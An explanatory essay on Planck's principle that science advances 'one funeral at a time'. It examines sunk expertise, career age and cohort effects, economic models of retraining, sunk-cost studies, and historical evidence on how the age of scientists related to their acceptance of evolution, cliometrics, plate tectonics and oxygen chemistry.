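# Career stage, sunk expertise and scientists' willingness to change fields

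## What is being claimed about senior scientists and new ideas?

Planck's principle is the claim that a new scientific idea wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because the opponents change their minds. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation started quantum theory. Most people know it as "science advances one funeral at a time." In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, treats it as folk mythology that comforts researchers whose papers have just been rejected. Others take it seriously, as an account of how science works or as a reason to discount what senior people in a field believe. The principle is hard to judge because people use the slogan for several different claims, some of which could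 be true while others are false.

### The quarrel behind Planck's remark

Planck made the remark in *A Scientific Autobiography* (1949), which appeared in English two years after his death, while describing a dispute about heat half a century earlier. Most physicists of the time thought heat passed from a hot body to a cold one much as a weight sinks from a greater height to a smaller one. Planck, building on the work of Rudolf Clausius, thought the two processes were fundamentally different because heat conduction is irreversible, meaning that nothing can completely undo it. He had argued this since his doctoral dissertation of 1879, with little success. His professors in Munich did not understand it, Gustav Kirchhoff disapproved of it, and Clausius did not answer his letters.

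Then a rival school called energetics emerged. Its supporters made the analogy between heat and falling weights one of their two basic laws, and concluded that thermodynamics did not need irreversibility. Some also disputed the existence of an absolute zero of temperature, arguing that only differences in temperature can be measured, as with height. Planck recalled that he could not get his arguments heard against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

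Planck's side eventually won, but through Ludwig Boltzmann's argument. Working from the theory that gases consist of atoms, Boltzmann found a quantity that constantly decreases in a gas and identified its negative with entropy, the quantity whose growth shows that a process is irreversible. Planck considered his own contribution superfluous. He concluded that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die "and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", rather than because they are persuaded.

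*Science Quotes by Max Planck*, from Today in Science History, reproduces the German sentence, which is a little milder than the English translation. Planck used the verb *pflegt* ("tends to" or "usually does"), which the translator dropped. Later readers have mostly treated the tendency he described as a law.

This is an odd moral to draw from the story, because Planck names no opponent whose death made a difference. By his own account, a better argument from atomic theory persuaded people. The sides did not divide by age either. Ostwald, born in 1853, was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, born in 1844, was older than both. Albert Einstein also remembered the reception differently. In *Max Planck as Scientist*, he praised Planck's short 1896 polemic against energetics and thought it had undoubtedly influenced people working in the area.

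Planck himself changed his mind. During the quarrel he was indifferent and even somewhat hostile to the atomic theory, because he held that entropy always increases, while Boltzmann treated the increase as a matter of probability. In late 1900, when he was forty-two, Planck adopted Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability because he needed a physical meaning for the radiation formula he had just found. His remark about scientific opponents dying out is remembered because of the work that followed.

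### How the remark became a slogan

In *Adage*, a note on the history of the phrase, O'Toole (2017) traced the funeral wording to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. A year later, Samuelson wrote of the Keynesian revolution in his textbook *Economics* that science had progressed "funeral by funeral".

Planck wrote that a new idea's opponents die and that newcomers grow up with the idea, but Samuelson's version leaves out the newcomers. A field can change through newcomers alone. Suppose all hundred members of a field oppose a theory, and the field then grows to a thousand as students who accept the theory join. The opponents shrink from the whole field to a tenth of it, even if none of them dies or changes their mind.

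Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the best-known scholarly use of Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that scientists in normal periods adhere to a paradigm, which supplies them with puzzles to solve. A scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with another.

Kuhn agreed with Planck only in part, though readers often cite him as if he simply agreed. He quoted Planck next to a passage in which Charles Darwin gave up on convincing experienced naturalists and looked to young ones instead. He added that Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory and Lord Kelvin never accepted the electromagnetic theory. But he thought lifelong resistance came from confidence that the older paradigm would eventually solve its problems, and that ordinary research depends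 on the same confidence. He rejected the usual reading, that scientists are only human and cannot admit error. He also thought that fields change mainly by conversion, because most scientists can be persuaded. They convert a few at a time, until the last holdouts (those who keep working within an approach after most colleagues have left it) have died. He wrote that few contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade between Priestley's chemistry and Antoine Lavoisier's.

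### Young, or new to the field

Planck's remark is often quoted alongside one by Kuhn, who wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm are almost always "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". Kuhn was writing about who invents new ideas, whereas Planck was writing about who accepts them, so evidence for one claim gives little support to the other. In a footnote to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called the point about youth a cliché, supported it only with the impression that a glance at any list of great theoretical contributions gives, and asked for systematic investigation.

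The "or" in Kuhn's sentence matters because a scientist can be young without being new to a field, or new without being young. A starting doctoral student is both. A physicist who moves into biology at fifty-five is only new, while a twenty-nine-year-old who has spent seven years mastering a field's standard technique is young but already committed. Kuhn's explanation, that these inventors have little prior practice tying them to the old rules, is about newness. On this view, age matters only because older people have usually been around longer. If age itself were the cause, perhaps through fading energy or less time left to profit from learning something, the physicist should behave like other people of fifty-five, whereas on Kuhn's explanation he should behave more like the student.

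Planck in 1900 is a fair example of how a scientist can meet one of the two conditions without the other. He was well past youth, but he had turned to the theory of radiation only in 1896. When his first attempt at the problem failed, he went back to thermodynamics, which he had practiced for twenty years and called his "home territory". Nobody else thought to use it on the problem. Planck related the entropy of the radiating bodies to their energy, while his competitors were all relating the intensity of radiation to temperature.

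If youth is what matters, a field that wants new ideas needs young people, but if being new to the field is what matters, it could also get those ideas by helping established scientists move into it.

### Four claims

People who say that science advances funeral by funeral may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Older scientists accept new theories later | The dates on which scientists of known age accepted a given theory, counting those who never did | Old and young accept at about the same time |
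| Older scientists take up new topics and methods less | The publication record of each scientist, compared with that scientist's own earlier work | The same people change direction as often late as early |
| Eminent scientists keep others out of a field | Entry by outsiders after a leading scientist suddenly disappears, compared with similar fields that lost nobody | Outsiders enter at the same rate in both |
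| Fields change by replacement more than by conversion | A count of how much of a shift in opinion came from people switching sides and how much from arrivals and departures | Most of the shift came from people switching |

A scientist can accept a theory without working on it, as Planck's later career shows. After 1900 he spent years trying to fit his new constant, the quantum of action, into classical physics. His failures convinced him that atomic problems called for totally new methods. Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger did most to develop those methods, and Planck wrote that he could no longer take an active part. He would therefore count as having changed his mind in a study of beliefs, though a study of research topics might well show no move to a new topic.

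The claim that senior scientists keep others out is a separate one, because it concerns how one scientist's presence affects other people's choices. Sometimes established scientists act as gatekeepers. In 1887 the Göttingen faculty gave Planck second prize in a competition and awarded no first prize, objecting to his remarks on a law proposed by Wilhelm Weber. Weber was Göttingen's professor of physics, and Planck had sided against him with Hermann von Helmholtz of Berlin. Planck was sure that this was why he didn't get first prize, but it also won him friends in Berlin, where he got a post two years later. A star scientist, one of the small elite of a field by citations, funding or honours, may keep others out without doing anything to block them. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, told Undark that a star can be powerful without exerting any power. Outsiders, meaning scientists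 of any age who have not been active in the subfield, may see who dominates it and decide to work elsewhere. This could happen even if the star welcomed every new idea. Research on what follows a star's death is about this effect, not about stubbornness.

Replacement is a claim about how support for a theory changes across a whole field. Suppose twenty of a field's hundred scientists accept a new theory, and ten years later seventy do. Over that decade thirty people left, three of them supporters, and thirty joined, all supporters. This turnover added twenty-seven supporters, so the other twenty-three must be people who stayed and changed their minds. Replacement therefore explains about half of the increase, though someone who saw only the retirements and new arrivals would attribute all of it to replacement.

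The claim that fields change through replacement is also independent of the claim that older scientists accept theories later. If no scientist ever changed their mind, fields would change entirely through replacement, and age would have no effect on who accepted a theory. If older scientists accepted a theory two years after younger ones, and everyone accepted it within five years, age would have a measurable effect but the field would change with little replacement. Historical tests have generally found that age only weakly predicts who accepts a new theory, which is evidence against the claim about older scientists but leaves the other three claims open.

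### Sunk expertise, career age and cohort

Sunk expertise is skill and knowledge that a scientist has spent years acquiring and that is much less useful outside the area in which she built it. For example, a biologist who finished her doctorate in 2000 may have spent her working life finding the shapes of proteins by growing them into crystals and passing X-rays through them. Growing a good crystal is a craft that took her years to learn. Another method, which uses an electron microscope on frozen samples, needs no crystals. If her colleagues move to it, her knowledge of proteins will still be useful, but her skill at growing crystals will lose most of its value.

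Her career age is the number of years since her doctorate (some researchers count from the first publication instead), so in 2025 it was twenty-five. She could have been fifty-two then, or sixty-five if she came to science late. Her cohort is the scientists who entered research at about the same time. Many of them learned to grow crystals because that was the main way to get a detailed structure when they trained. Someone starting in 2020 might first learn to freeze samples and never grow a crystal.

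Sunk expertise usually builds up with career age but, unlike career age, it is specific to an area. If the biologist had switched to the microscope in 2010, her career age in 2025 would still have been twenty-five, but far less of her skill would have been specific to working with crystals.

### Why age, year and cohort will not come apart

Suppose a survey finds that scientists with high career ages use a new method less than their junior colleagues do. It is tempting to conclude that long careers make people less willing to change. The trouble is an identity:

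career age = current year − starting year

A scientist's career age is the current year minus the year they started. In a survey from a single year, scientists with a higher career age therefore also started earlier, so the senior group differs from the junior one in both experience and training.

Following the same people over time seems like the way out, but then the calendar moves as they age. The method gets cheaper, or funders start to favour it. To see how bad the problem is, let a scientist's use of the method (the percentage of her papers that rely on it) change by *A* points for each year of career age, by *T* points for each calendar year, and by *S* points for each year later that she started. There are three comparisons a researcher can make:

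- Senior and junior scientists in the same year differ by *A* − *S* for each year of career age.
- One cohort followed over time changes by *A* + *T* a year.
- Scientists at the same career age, observed in successive years, differ by *T* + *S* a year.

None of these is *A*, the effect of a lengthening career. Combining them does not help, since subtracting the last from the one before it gives *A* − *S* again. Suppose the survey shows use falling by one point for each year of career age, while each cohort's use stays flat over time. One explanation is that a lengthening career lowers use by a point a year (*A* = −1), while the method's general spread raises everyone's use by a point a year (*T* = 1, *S* = 0). The other is that neither career length nor calendar year has any effect (*A* = 0, *T* = 0), and each new cohort starts with use a point higher than the previous one and stays at that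 level (*S* = 1). Both explanations predict the same data, so a larger sample would not separate them.

If the cause is how one cohort was trained, senior scientists' resistance to new ideas will end when that cohort retires, but if the cause is lengthening careers, it will never go away, because today's junior scientists will become resistant too.

The data cannot show how much of a steady, straight-line trend is due to career age, calendar year or cohort, but they can show a sharp change at a particular career age. If use of a method fell sharply twenty years into a career in every cohort, whatever the year, that would be good evidence of something happening at that stage. Researchers can also replace "cohort" with whatever they think it stands for, such as whether a doctoral programme taught the method, and measure that directly. Or they can look for an event, like the unexpected death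 of a leading scientist, that changes who is in a field without changing the age or training of those who remain. Many studies assume that one of these three effects is zero, so their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

Age in years has the same problem, with year of birth in place of starting year. It also mixes up getting older with getting established. According to US National Institutes of Health figures reported by Undark, the average age of scientists receiving their first big research grant was about 36 in 1980 and 42 in 2016. A typical 40-year-old scientist had therefore held such a grant for about four years in 1980, but was still about two years from getting one in 2016. Career age is a better measure but still imperfect, because young scientists now also spend longer in temporary postdoctoral posts before starting their own laboratories.

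The effects of long experience are hardest to separate from the effects of starting early when a field is new. In AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, the early specialists still lead, fund, review or mentor much of the work. Almost everyone with long experience in alignment joined in the same few early years, when the field was small, so a survey of the field today could not distinguish the two effects.

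## Why might deep expertise make a scientist slower to change?

A biologist who has spent twenty-five years growing protein crystals could have several reasons for not switching to electron microscopy. She might produce more by staying with crystals, or she might not want her training to go to waste. She might know weaknesses of the new method that newcomers don't. Or she might not want to give up the reputation she built on crystals. Only some of these reasons are mistakes, and each should produce a different pattern in who changes direction and when.

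### What a switch costs and when it pays

Economists treat learning as an investment: people produce less now so that they can produce more later. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, built on work by Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer to model how people spread this investment over their lives. They do most of it when young, mainly because they have longer to collect the returns.

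Suppose the biologist produces 10 units of research a year with crystals. If she switches to the microscope, she will produce 4 units a year for two years while she learns, then 13 a year. Let *T* now stand for the number of years she has left to work. Staying gives her 10*T* units. Switching gives her 8 units in the first two years and 13 in each of the other *T* − 2, which comes to 13*T* − 18. Switching therefore pays only if

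13*T* − 18 > 10*T*, so *T* must exceed 6.

A less expert colleague produces only 7 units a year with crystals but would do as well as the biologist after switching. The colleague produces more by switching if 13*T* − 18 exceeds 7*T*, which requires only that *T* exceed 3.

| Years left | Total from switching | Expert's total from staying | Colleague's total from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
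| 5 | 47 | 50 | 35 |
| 15 | 177 | 150 | 105 |

Remaining career and depth of skill affect the decision separately. With five years left, the expert should stay in her field, while her less skilled colleague should switch. With fifteen years left, the expert should switch, even though her skill is the same. If she plans to retire at sixty-seven, she should switch if she is fifty-two now and stay if she is sixty-five. Her career age is the same in both cases, so a study that recorded only career age would treat them as identical.

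The number of years left has much more effect near the end of a career than in the middle. In Ben-Porath's model, an extra unit of skill is worth

*a* / (*r* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *d*)*T*))

where *a* is what the unit earns in a year, *r* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which skill deteriorates. If *r* and *d* add up to 10% a year, a skill that earns 1 a year is worth 9.5 with thirty years left, 8.6 with twenty, 6.3 with ten and 3.9 with five. Going from thirty years to twenty takes away 9% of the value, while going from ten to five takes away 38%. So if scientists in their forties already avoid new methods, approaching retirement is probably not the reason.

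Ben-Porath also considered whether skilled people give up more work to learn the same amount. A skilled person gives up more by studying for an hour, because she could have spent it on more productive work, but she may also learn more in that hour. In his basic model these effects cancel exactly, though he allowed that either could be larger. Suppose the biologist's knowledge of proteins lets her learn the microscope in one year instead of two. Switching then gives her 13*T* − 9 units, so it is worthwhile if *T* exceeds 3, the same threshold as for the colleague who takes two years. Expertise delays a switch when it makes a scientist much more productive in her old work but does little to help her learn the new work.

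Ben-Porath treated skill as one uniform stock, so his model leaves out skills that are valuable in one area and useless in another. Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) studied such skills by comparing how the US labour market adjusted to new manufacturing technology in the early twentieth century and to information technology in the late twentieth century. They argue that when an innovation needs skills unlike those used in the rest of the economy, adjustment is slower and depends more on young people entering than on older workers moving. Change can therefore be slow without anyone being stubborn, because it happens as new workers replace older ones. Their evidence is about workers in general, though, and scientists may have more freedom to retrain.

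*The Economics of Has-beens* (MacDonald and Weisbach, 2004) models what happens to older workers who don't retrain. Young workers learn the newest technology and become more productive, which lowers the value of what older workers produce (Washington University, *Advances in technology impact value of workers' skills*, 2004). Experience only partly protects the older workers' incomes. The paper's example is architecture, where anecdotes and some data suggest the effect is extreme.

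The biologist's 10 units a year may not last either. If staying comes to yield only 8, switching is worthwhile when *T* exceeds 3.6. With three years left she should still stay, even though her work has lost a fifth of its value. A senior scientist can therefore be right not to learn new methods, even when she sees her own going out of date. But the model is not evidence that older workers fail to retrain, because MacDonald and Weisbach assume that retraining is not worthwhile for them.

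### Sunk costs and skills that still work

This calculation leaves out the years the biologist spent learning to grow crystals because they are a sunk cost, meaning that she cannot get them back whatever she does next. Her skill is not a sunk cost, since it will go on producing 10 units a year if she stays. She commits the sunk-cost fallacy if she stays because of the years she spent acquiring that skill. With ten years left, switching would give her 112 units and staying 100, so staying to avoid wasting her training would be a mistake. With five years left, staying is the better choice, even if she makes it for that reason.

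*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known experiments on the sunk cost fallacy. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar and had finished 90% of the work, while a rival was already selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would pay to finish the plane. When other students were asked whether to spend their last $1 million of research funds on starting such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes.

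Another of their experiments is closer to a change of scientific method. Participants imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their own and cost about half as much to run. Having just paid for a press made some people turn down the better one. Of those who had bought a press, 43 of 81 took the offer, compared with 49 of 64 who had bought trucks.

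Those choices were imaginary, but Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The experiment had only 54 people, and the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction. Over the last five plays there was no significant difference. If the effect of a sunk cost fades within a year, training from twenty years ago may have little influence on a scientist's choices now. Some evidence also comes from real business decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes research by the economist Guenzel, who found that what firms had sunk into acquisitions affected how readily they sold them.

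In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 on people's reluctance to be wasteful. With 659 participants, they reproduced two of the three results, but the standardised effect sizes were smaller, at 0.26 compared with 0.43 originally and 0.09 compared with 0.23.

Scientists mostly invest time and effort rather than money, and it is unclear how strong the sunk-cost effect is for those investments. In *Age Differences in Sunk Cost Decisions for Oneself Versus a Loved One*, Strough, Bruine de Bruin and Parker (2023) surveyed 1,075 Americans about a failing project of their own. People of all ages were more willing to start over if they had put in time than if they had put in money. But another team repeated an older study that had found weaker effects for time, and Chambers (2023) judged the results mixed in *Mixed evidence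 for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*. A further study reported a sunk-cost effect for purely behavioural investments, which involve no money. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later paper, whose author tried three times to reproduce that result and failed.

Most studies find that older people are less prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than younger people, which is evidence against the fallacy as the reason senior scientists change less. The Association for Psychological Science's *Age-Old Money Matters* describes an experiment in which JoNell Strough and colleagues asked students and senior citizens how long they would watch a boring film. The students said they would watch for longer if they had paid $10.95 than if the film was free, while the older adults said they would watch for the same time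 either way. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) also concluded from a meta-analysis that older adults are less likely to commit the fallacy.

A research career is more like a half-finished project than a film, and for projects the age difference is less clear. Hamzagic, Mah and colleagues (2025), in *Sunk-cost judgments across the child to adult lifespan*, note that Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect declined with age in decisions about using something already paid for, but not in decisions about whether to continue a project. In their own two experiments, with 1,060 people aged 2 to 97, the effect was roughly stable through adulthood. It fell slightly in old age when the question was about eating a bad pizza, but not when it was about finishing a dull puzzle. *Sunk costs, psychological symptomology, and help seeking* reports only a modest decline across most age brackets and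 a marked one among older adults. In both papers, the effect changes little over the ages that make up most of a scientist's working life.

Most of these studies compare people of different ages at one time, so they cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of birth cohort. One exception in the review by Hamzagic and colleagues followed 278 people aged 60 to 85 and found no change. The studies also tend to ask everyone about the same small investment, whereas a senior scientist has sunk far more than a junior one. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that people are more inclined to persist the more they have sunk. The fallacy could therefore still hold back someone who spent unusually long learning a method, but it poorly explains a general decline in flexibility with age.

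Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often rational to take past costs into account, because they carry information, because reputation is at stake, or because money and time are limited. A scientist who has spent eight years on a problem she expected to take ten may be close to the answer. If she is known for abandoning projects, she may have trouble recruiting students. If she has spent most of her grant on equipment for growing crystals, she may be unable to afford a microscope.

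### Evidence the expert already has

An expert may also resist a new theory because she knows more of the evidence for the old one. Suppose she thinks the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the old theory, while a novice thinks they are even. Both then see a result that is ten times as likely under the new theory as under the old. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, each should shift their odds by a factor of ten towards the new theory. The expert still favours the old theory by 2 to 1, while the novice now favours the new one by 10 to 1.

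The expert has responded to the evidence exactly as much as the novice, but someone who recorded only which theory each favoured would think the novice open-minded and the expert closed-minded. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the expert to 5 to 1 in favour of the new theory. Strong prior evidence therefore explains why an expert accepts a theory later, but not why she would keep rejecting it as results accumulate. The confidence that Kuhn saw in holdouts could last a lifetime only if it were very strong or the evidence against their theory were weak.

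Her odds of 20 to 1 are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. If twenty colleagues tell her the old theory is right, but all learned it from the same textbook, she should not count them as twenty separate pieces of evidence. She may also disagree with the novice about how much the new result shows. If she knows that the instrument often misleads people, she might treat the result as favouring the new theory by only 3 to 1, which would leave her still favouring the old one by almost 7 to 1. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether her discounting of the result reflects expert knowledge or is an excuse.

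Past investment might also affect belief directly. In another version of the airline experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked participants how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average answer was 41% if the company had already spent the $10 million and 34% if it had spent nothing. Evidence favouring the plane by roughly 1.3 to 1 would produce the same shift, which is much weaker than an expert's 20 to 1. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing.

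Even conclusive evidence that the microscope is the better method might not persuade the biologist to switch to it. With four years left, she could still get more done with crystals (40 units) than with the microscope (34 units).

### Reputation and identity

The founder of an approach may lose more by leaving it than an equally skilled user would. She attracts students and grants because of her association with it, and if she leaves, people may conclude that she was wrong for years. Suppose that by leaving she would lose the equivalent of 9 units of research. Switching would then give her 13*T* − 27, and she would need more than nine years for the switch to be worthwhile, instead of more than six.

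A scientist may find it painful to admit, even to herself, that she was wrong. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) describes a theory of self-justification, which holds that people continue with a failing course of action to avoid admitting that their earlier decisions were flawed. This motive should be strongest in people who feel personally responsible for those decisions. Arkes and Blumer cite an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which business students who felt responsible for a decision put more money into it when it had failed than when it had succeeded.

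Other experiments give this theory less support, although one result from Arkes and Blumer fits it. When they described the airline in the third person, 64% of participants (37 of 58) would finish the plane, compared with 85% (41 of 48) of those who had imagined being its president. They also asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. Of the students who imagined having paid for both, 54% chose the $100 trip, as did 51% of those who imagined winning a free trip and being told what each was worth. The winners had spent nothing, so this casts doubt on whether sunk costs explained the first group's choice. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues found that participants were equally prone to the fallacy whether they imagined themselves or another person in the situation.

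None of these participants had built a career on what they were asked to give up, so the experiments provide little evidence about how hard it would be for a scientist to abandon an approach she founded.

### Why established scientists may find change easier

Established scientists also have advantages that make changing direction easier. Ben-Porath assumed that people can borrow as much as they like against future earnings, and he left uncertainty out of his model. A junior scientist can't borrow against papers she will write in ten years. Suppose the less expert colleague has a contract that ends if she produces fewer than 6 units in any year. With thirty years left, she would produce 372 units if she switched and 210 if she stayed. But she would produce only 4 units in her first year with the microscope and lose her job. The biologist has a permanent post and would keep it through two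 years of low output.

The biologist may not have to learn the microscope herself. If she runs a large laboratory, she can hire someone who already knows how to use it, or assign one student to it while the others continue with crystals. If the attempt fails, she loses a small part of her output, whereas a junior scientist working alone might lose all of her output from that period. Reputation can also help if funders are more willing to back an unproven idea from someone they already trust. Researchers can look for these effects after scientists receive tenure or large prizes, and can use publication records to measure how much scientists' work suffers when they move.

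Over a career, scientists tend to gain security, which could make changing fields easier, but they also have fewer years left and more specialized skill, which could discourage it. These effects could roughly cancel out, so senior and junior scientists might change direction equally often even if career stage matters. To separate the effects, researchers need to compare scientists who differ in one of these respects and are otherwise alike.

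| Explanation | Who should change least | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few years left | Scientists near retirement, whatever their skill | Equally skilled scientists move as often with five years left as with twenty-five |
| Sunk expertise | Scientists whose skill is worth much less outside their area, at any age | Specialists move as readily as generalists who have the same number of years left |
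| Sunk-cost fallacy | Scientists who paid most for their training, among those with equal skill and prospects | The past cost of training makes no difference once skill and prospects are equal |
| Stronger prior evidence | Scientists who know the most evidence for the old theory, though they should come round as results accumulate | Well-informed scientists accept the new theory as early as novices do, or never accept it however strong the evidence |
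| Reputation and identity | Founders and public defenders of an approach | Founders leave as readily as equally skilled users |
| Security and resources | Scientists on temporary contracts or with little funding | Scientists move no more often after they get permanent posts or large grants |

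## Have older scientists been slower to accept new theories?

Older scientists have often been somewhat slower than younger ones to accept a new theory, but in most measured cases the difference was small, and in geology it was reversed for several years. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests have consistently found little support for the idea that established scientists are slow to accept new theories. The historian of science Frank Sulloway found a much larger effect of age across 28 controversies. The disagreement is partly about the evidence, but it also arises because researchers measured different things and stopped measuring at different times.

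### Darwin's British colleagues

When Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, he did not expect many experienced naturalists to accept his theory. In a 1978 paper with Tessner and Diamond, the philosopher of biology David Hull checked whether Darwin was right. The paper is still the best-known test of Planck's principle. They used British scientists' writings to work out who accepted the evolution of species and when. Later writers have cited the paper both as confirming the principle and as refuting it.

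According to Nintil, a blog about science and technology, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted the theory within ten years. Those who accepted it were 39.6 years old on average and the holdouts were 48.1, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, however, gives a sample of 78 scientists and reports that age had no influence. Its account relies partly on a later note by Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995), who may have counted a different set of people.

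The two accounts of age are easier to reconcile than the two sample sizes, because they draw on different results from the same study. Scientists who had not accepted the theory by 1869 were clearly older than those who had. Among those who had accepted it, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. Someone who reports only the second result will say that age did not matter.

About three-quarters of the sample accepted evolution within a decade, so its acceptance in British science did not depend on their deaths. They accepted that species descend from earlier species, but many of them doubted natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how this happens. Biologists generally came to accept natural selection only in the 1930s and 1940s, by which time everyone in the sample was dead. The same scientists would look much less open-minded in a study that took natural selection as the new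 theory.

### How a large age gap can explain little

A gap of 8.5 years sounds large, while "less than 10% of the variation" sounds negligible, yet both describe the same 67 people. To get the second figure, give each accepter a score of 1 and each holdout a score of 0, and square the correlation between score and age. This works out as

share explained = *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*² / *s*²

where *p* is the proportion who accepted, *g* is the gap in average age, and *s* is the standard deviation of age in the whole sample, a measure of how spread out the ages are. With 50 accepters out of 67 and a gap of 8.5 years, the top of the fraction is 13.7. The share then depends on the spread of ages.

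| Standard deviation of ages | Share of variation explained by age | Chance that a random holdout is older than a random accepter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 21% | 80% |
| 12 years | 9.5% | 70% |
| 16 years | 5% | 65% |

The last column assumes that ages in each group follow a bell curve. Age explains less than 10% only if the standard deviation of ages was at least 11.7 years, which is plausible for a group ranging from young men to retired ones.

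If it was 12, a straight line through these figures puts the chance of accepting evolution by 1869 at about 88% for a scientist of thirty and 54% for one of sixty. That difference is substantial, but age explains little of the variation in acceptance because most of the young accepted, more than half of the old did too, and whatever else separated accepters from holdouts was unrelated to age. Age is therefore a poor guide to what a particular scientist will do, though a field of sixty-year-olds could still behave differently from a field of thirty-year-olds.

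The sample is also small. Assuming the same spread of ages, the data are compatible with a true gap of about two to fifteen years.

### Economic historians and cliometrics

Diamond later tested the principle on his own in cliometrics, a field with many living members. Lyons, Cain and Williamson describe cliometrics as economic history done with quantitative evidence, economic theory and formal models. A small group of North American scholars began it in the 1950s. It required mathematics and statistics that traditional historians had had no reason to learn, so sunk expertise should have held older scholars back.

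Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, recorded economic historians' years of birth and doctorate and classified each person as a cliometrician or not, stopping arbitrarily at the 117th person. Those born later were more likely to be cliometricians. The relationship was statistically significant, but year of birth again explained less than 10% of the variance. This figure is a pseudo-R², a counterpart of the share in the formula above for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, and it has the same limitation. It shows that year of birth did not clearly separate cliometricians from other economic historians, but it does not show how much more likely younger economic historians were to be cliometricians.

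His study measures whether people adopted new methods more than whether they believed in them, since someone who admired cliometrics but kept working from parish registers would count as an opponent. Younger people could learn cliometrics as students, so the effect of growing older might be smaller than the effect he found.

### Early and late converts in geology and chemistry

In the 1960s most geologists believed that the continents stay where they are. By the early 1970s the great majority had adopted plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust is divided into large plates that slowly move. Peter Messeri (1988) studied 96 North American earth scientists through this change. He used their publications to identify the year each began to assume in their work that the crust moves. He also gathered information on their training, research interests and careers to check whether eminence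 or specialty explained any apparent effect of age.

Scientists who had adopted the new approach by 1963 were, on average, nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who adopted it in 1964, the difference was twenty-three years. Opinion in the field began to shift in 1966, after discoveries about the sea floor, the earth's magnetic field and earthquakes. The difference then shrank and eventually reversed, with younger scientists adopting the approach more readily.

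Hektoen International's summary, that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, is true only of the first phase. A study that stopped in 1964 would have found that experience makes scientists more receptive, one that started in 1968 might have found the opposite, and one that averaged over the whole period could have found no effect.

Messeri argues that the risk of adopting the theory changed. When most of a field regards a theory as heresy, adopting it can damage a career, but permanent posts and established reputations give senior scientists the security to take that risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and whatever makes younger scientists quicker to adopt it becomes the main influence. The weakness in this argument is that few people adopted the theory early, so a few men like Harry Hess of Princeton, who was in his fifties and one of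 its main advocates, could produce most of a nineteen-year difference.

The chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century followed a similar course. Chemists had explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but Antoine Lavoisier explained it as combination with oxygen. McCann (1978) studied scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that older authors used the oxygen theory less. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became more likely than older ones to convert only after 1785, when most of the conversions took place. This fits Messeri's account, though he already knew McCann's results when he proposed it, so geology is the fairer test. Friendship may explain the early conversions better than job security does, since Lavoisier was in his thirties and the people he talked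 to may well have been past their student years.

McCann also thought that the average age of a scientific community affected all its members. French scientists were getting younger on average in this period and British ones older, and he argued that this slowed acceptance in Britain among scientists of every age. If so, comparing old and young scientists within Britain would miss most of the effect, because the young were slow too. But this argument rests on only two countries, and they differed in many other ways. For example, Lavoisier lived in France.

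### Sulloway's contrary case

Sulloway's *Born to Rebel* (1996) is mainly about birth order, and argues that firstborn children tend to defend established ideas and younger siblings to attack them. A later chapter, as described by Nintil, covers 28 scientific controversies from 1543 to the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. People below the sample's average age were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as people above it. Sulloway also reports that supporters and opponents differed in average age by 14.6 years, and that the most committed on each side differed by nearly twice that. A gap of 14.6 years would ordinarily go with a ratio well above 1.6, so the two figures may not describe the same comparison.

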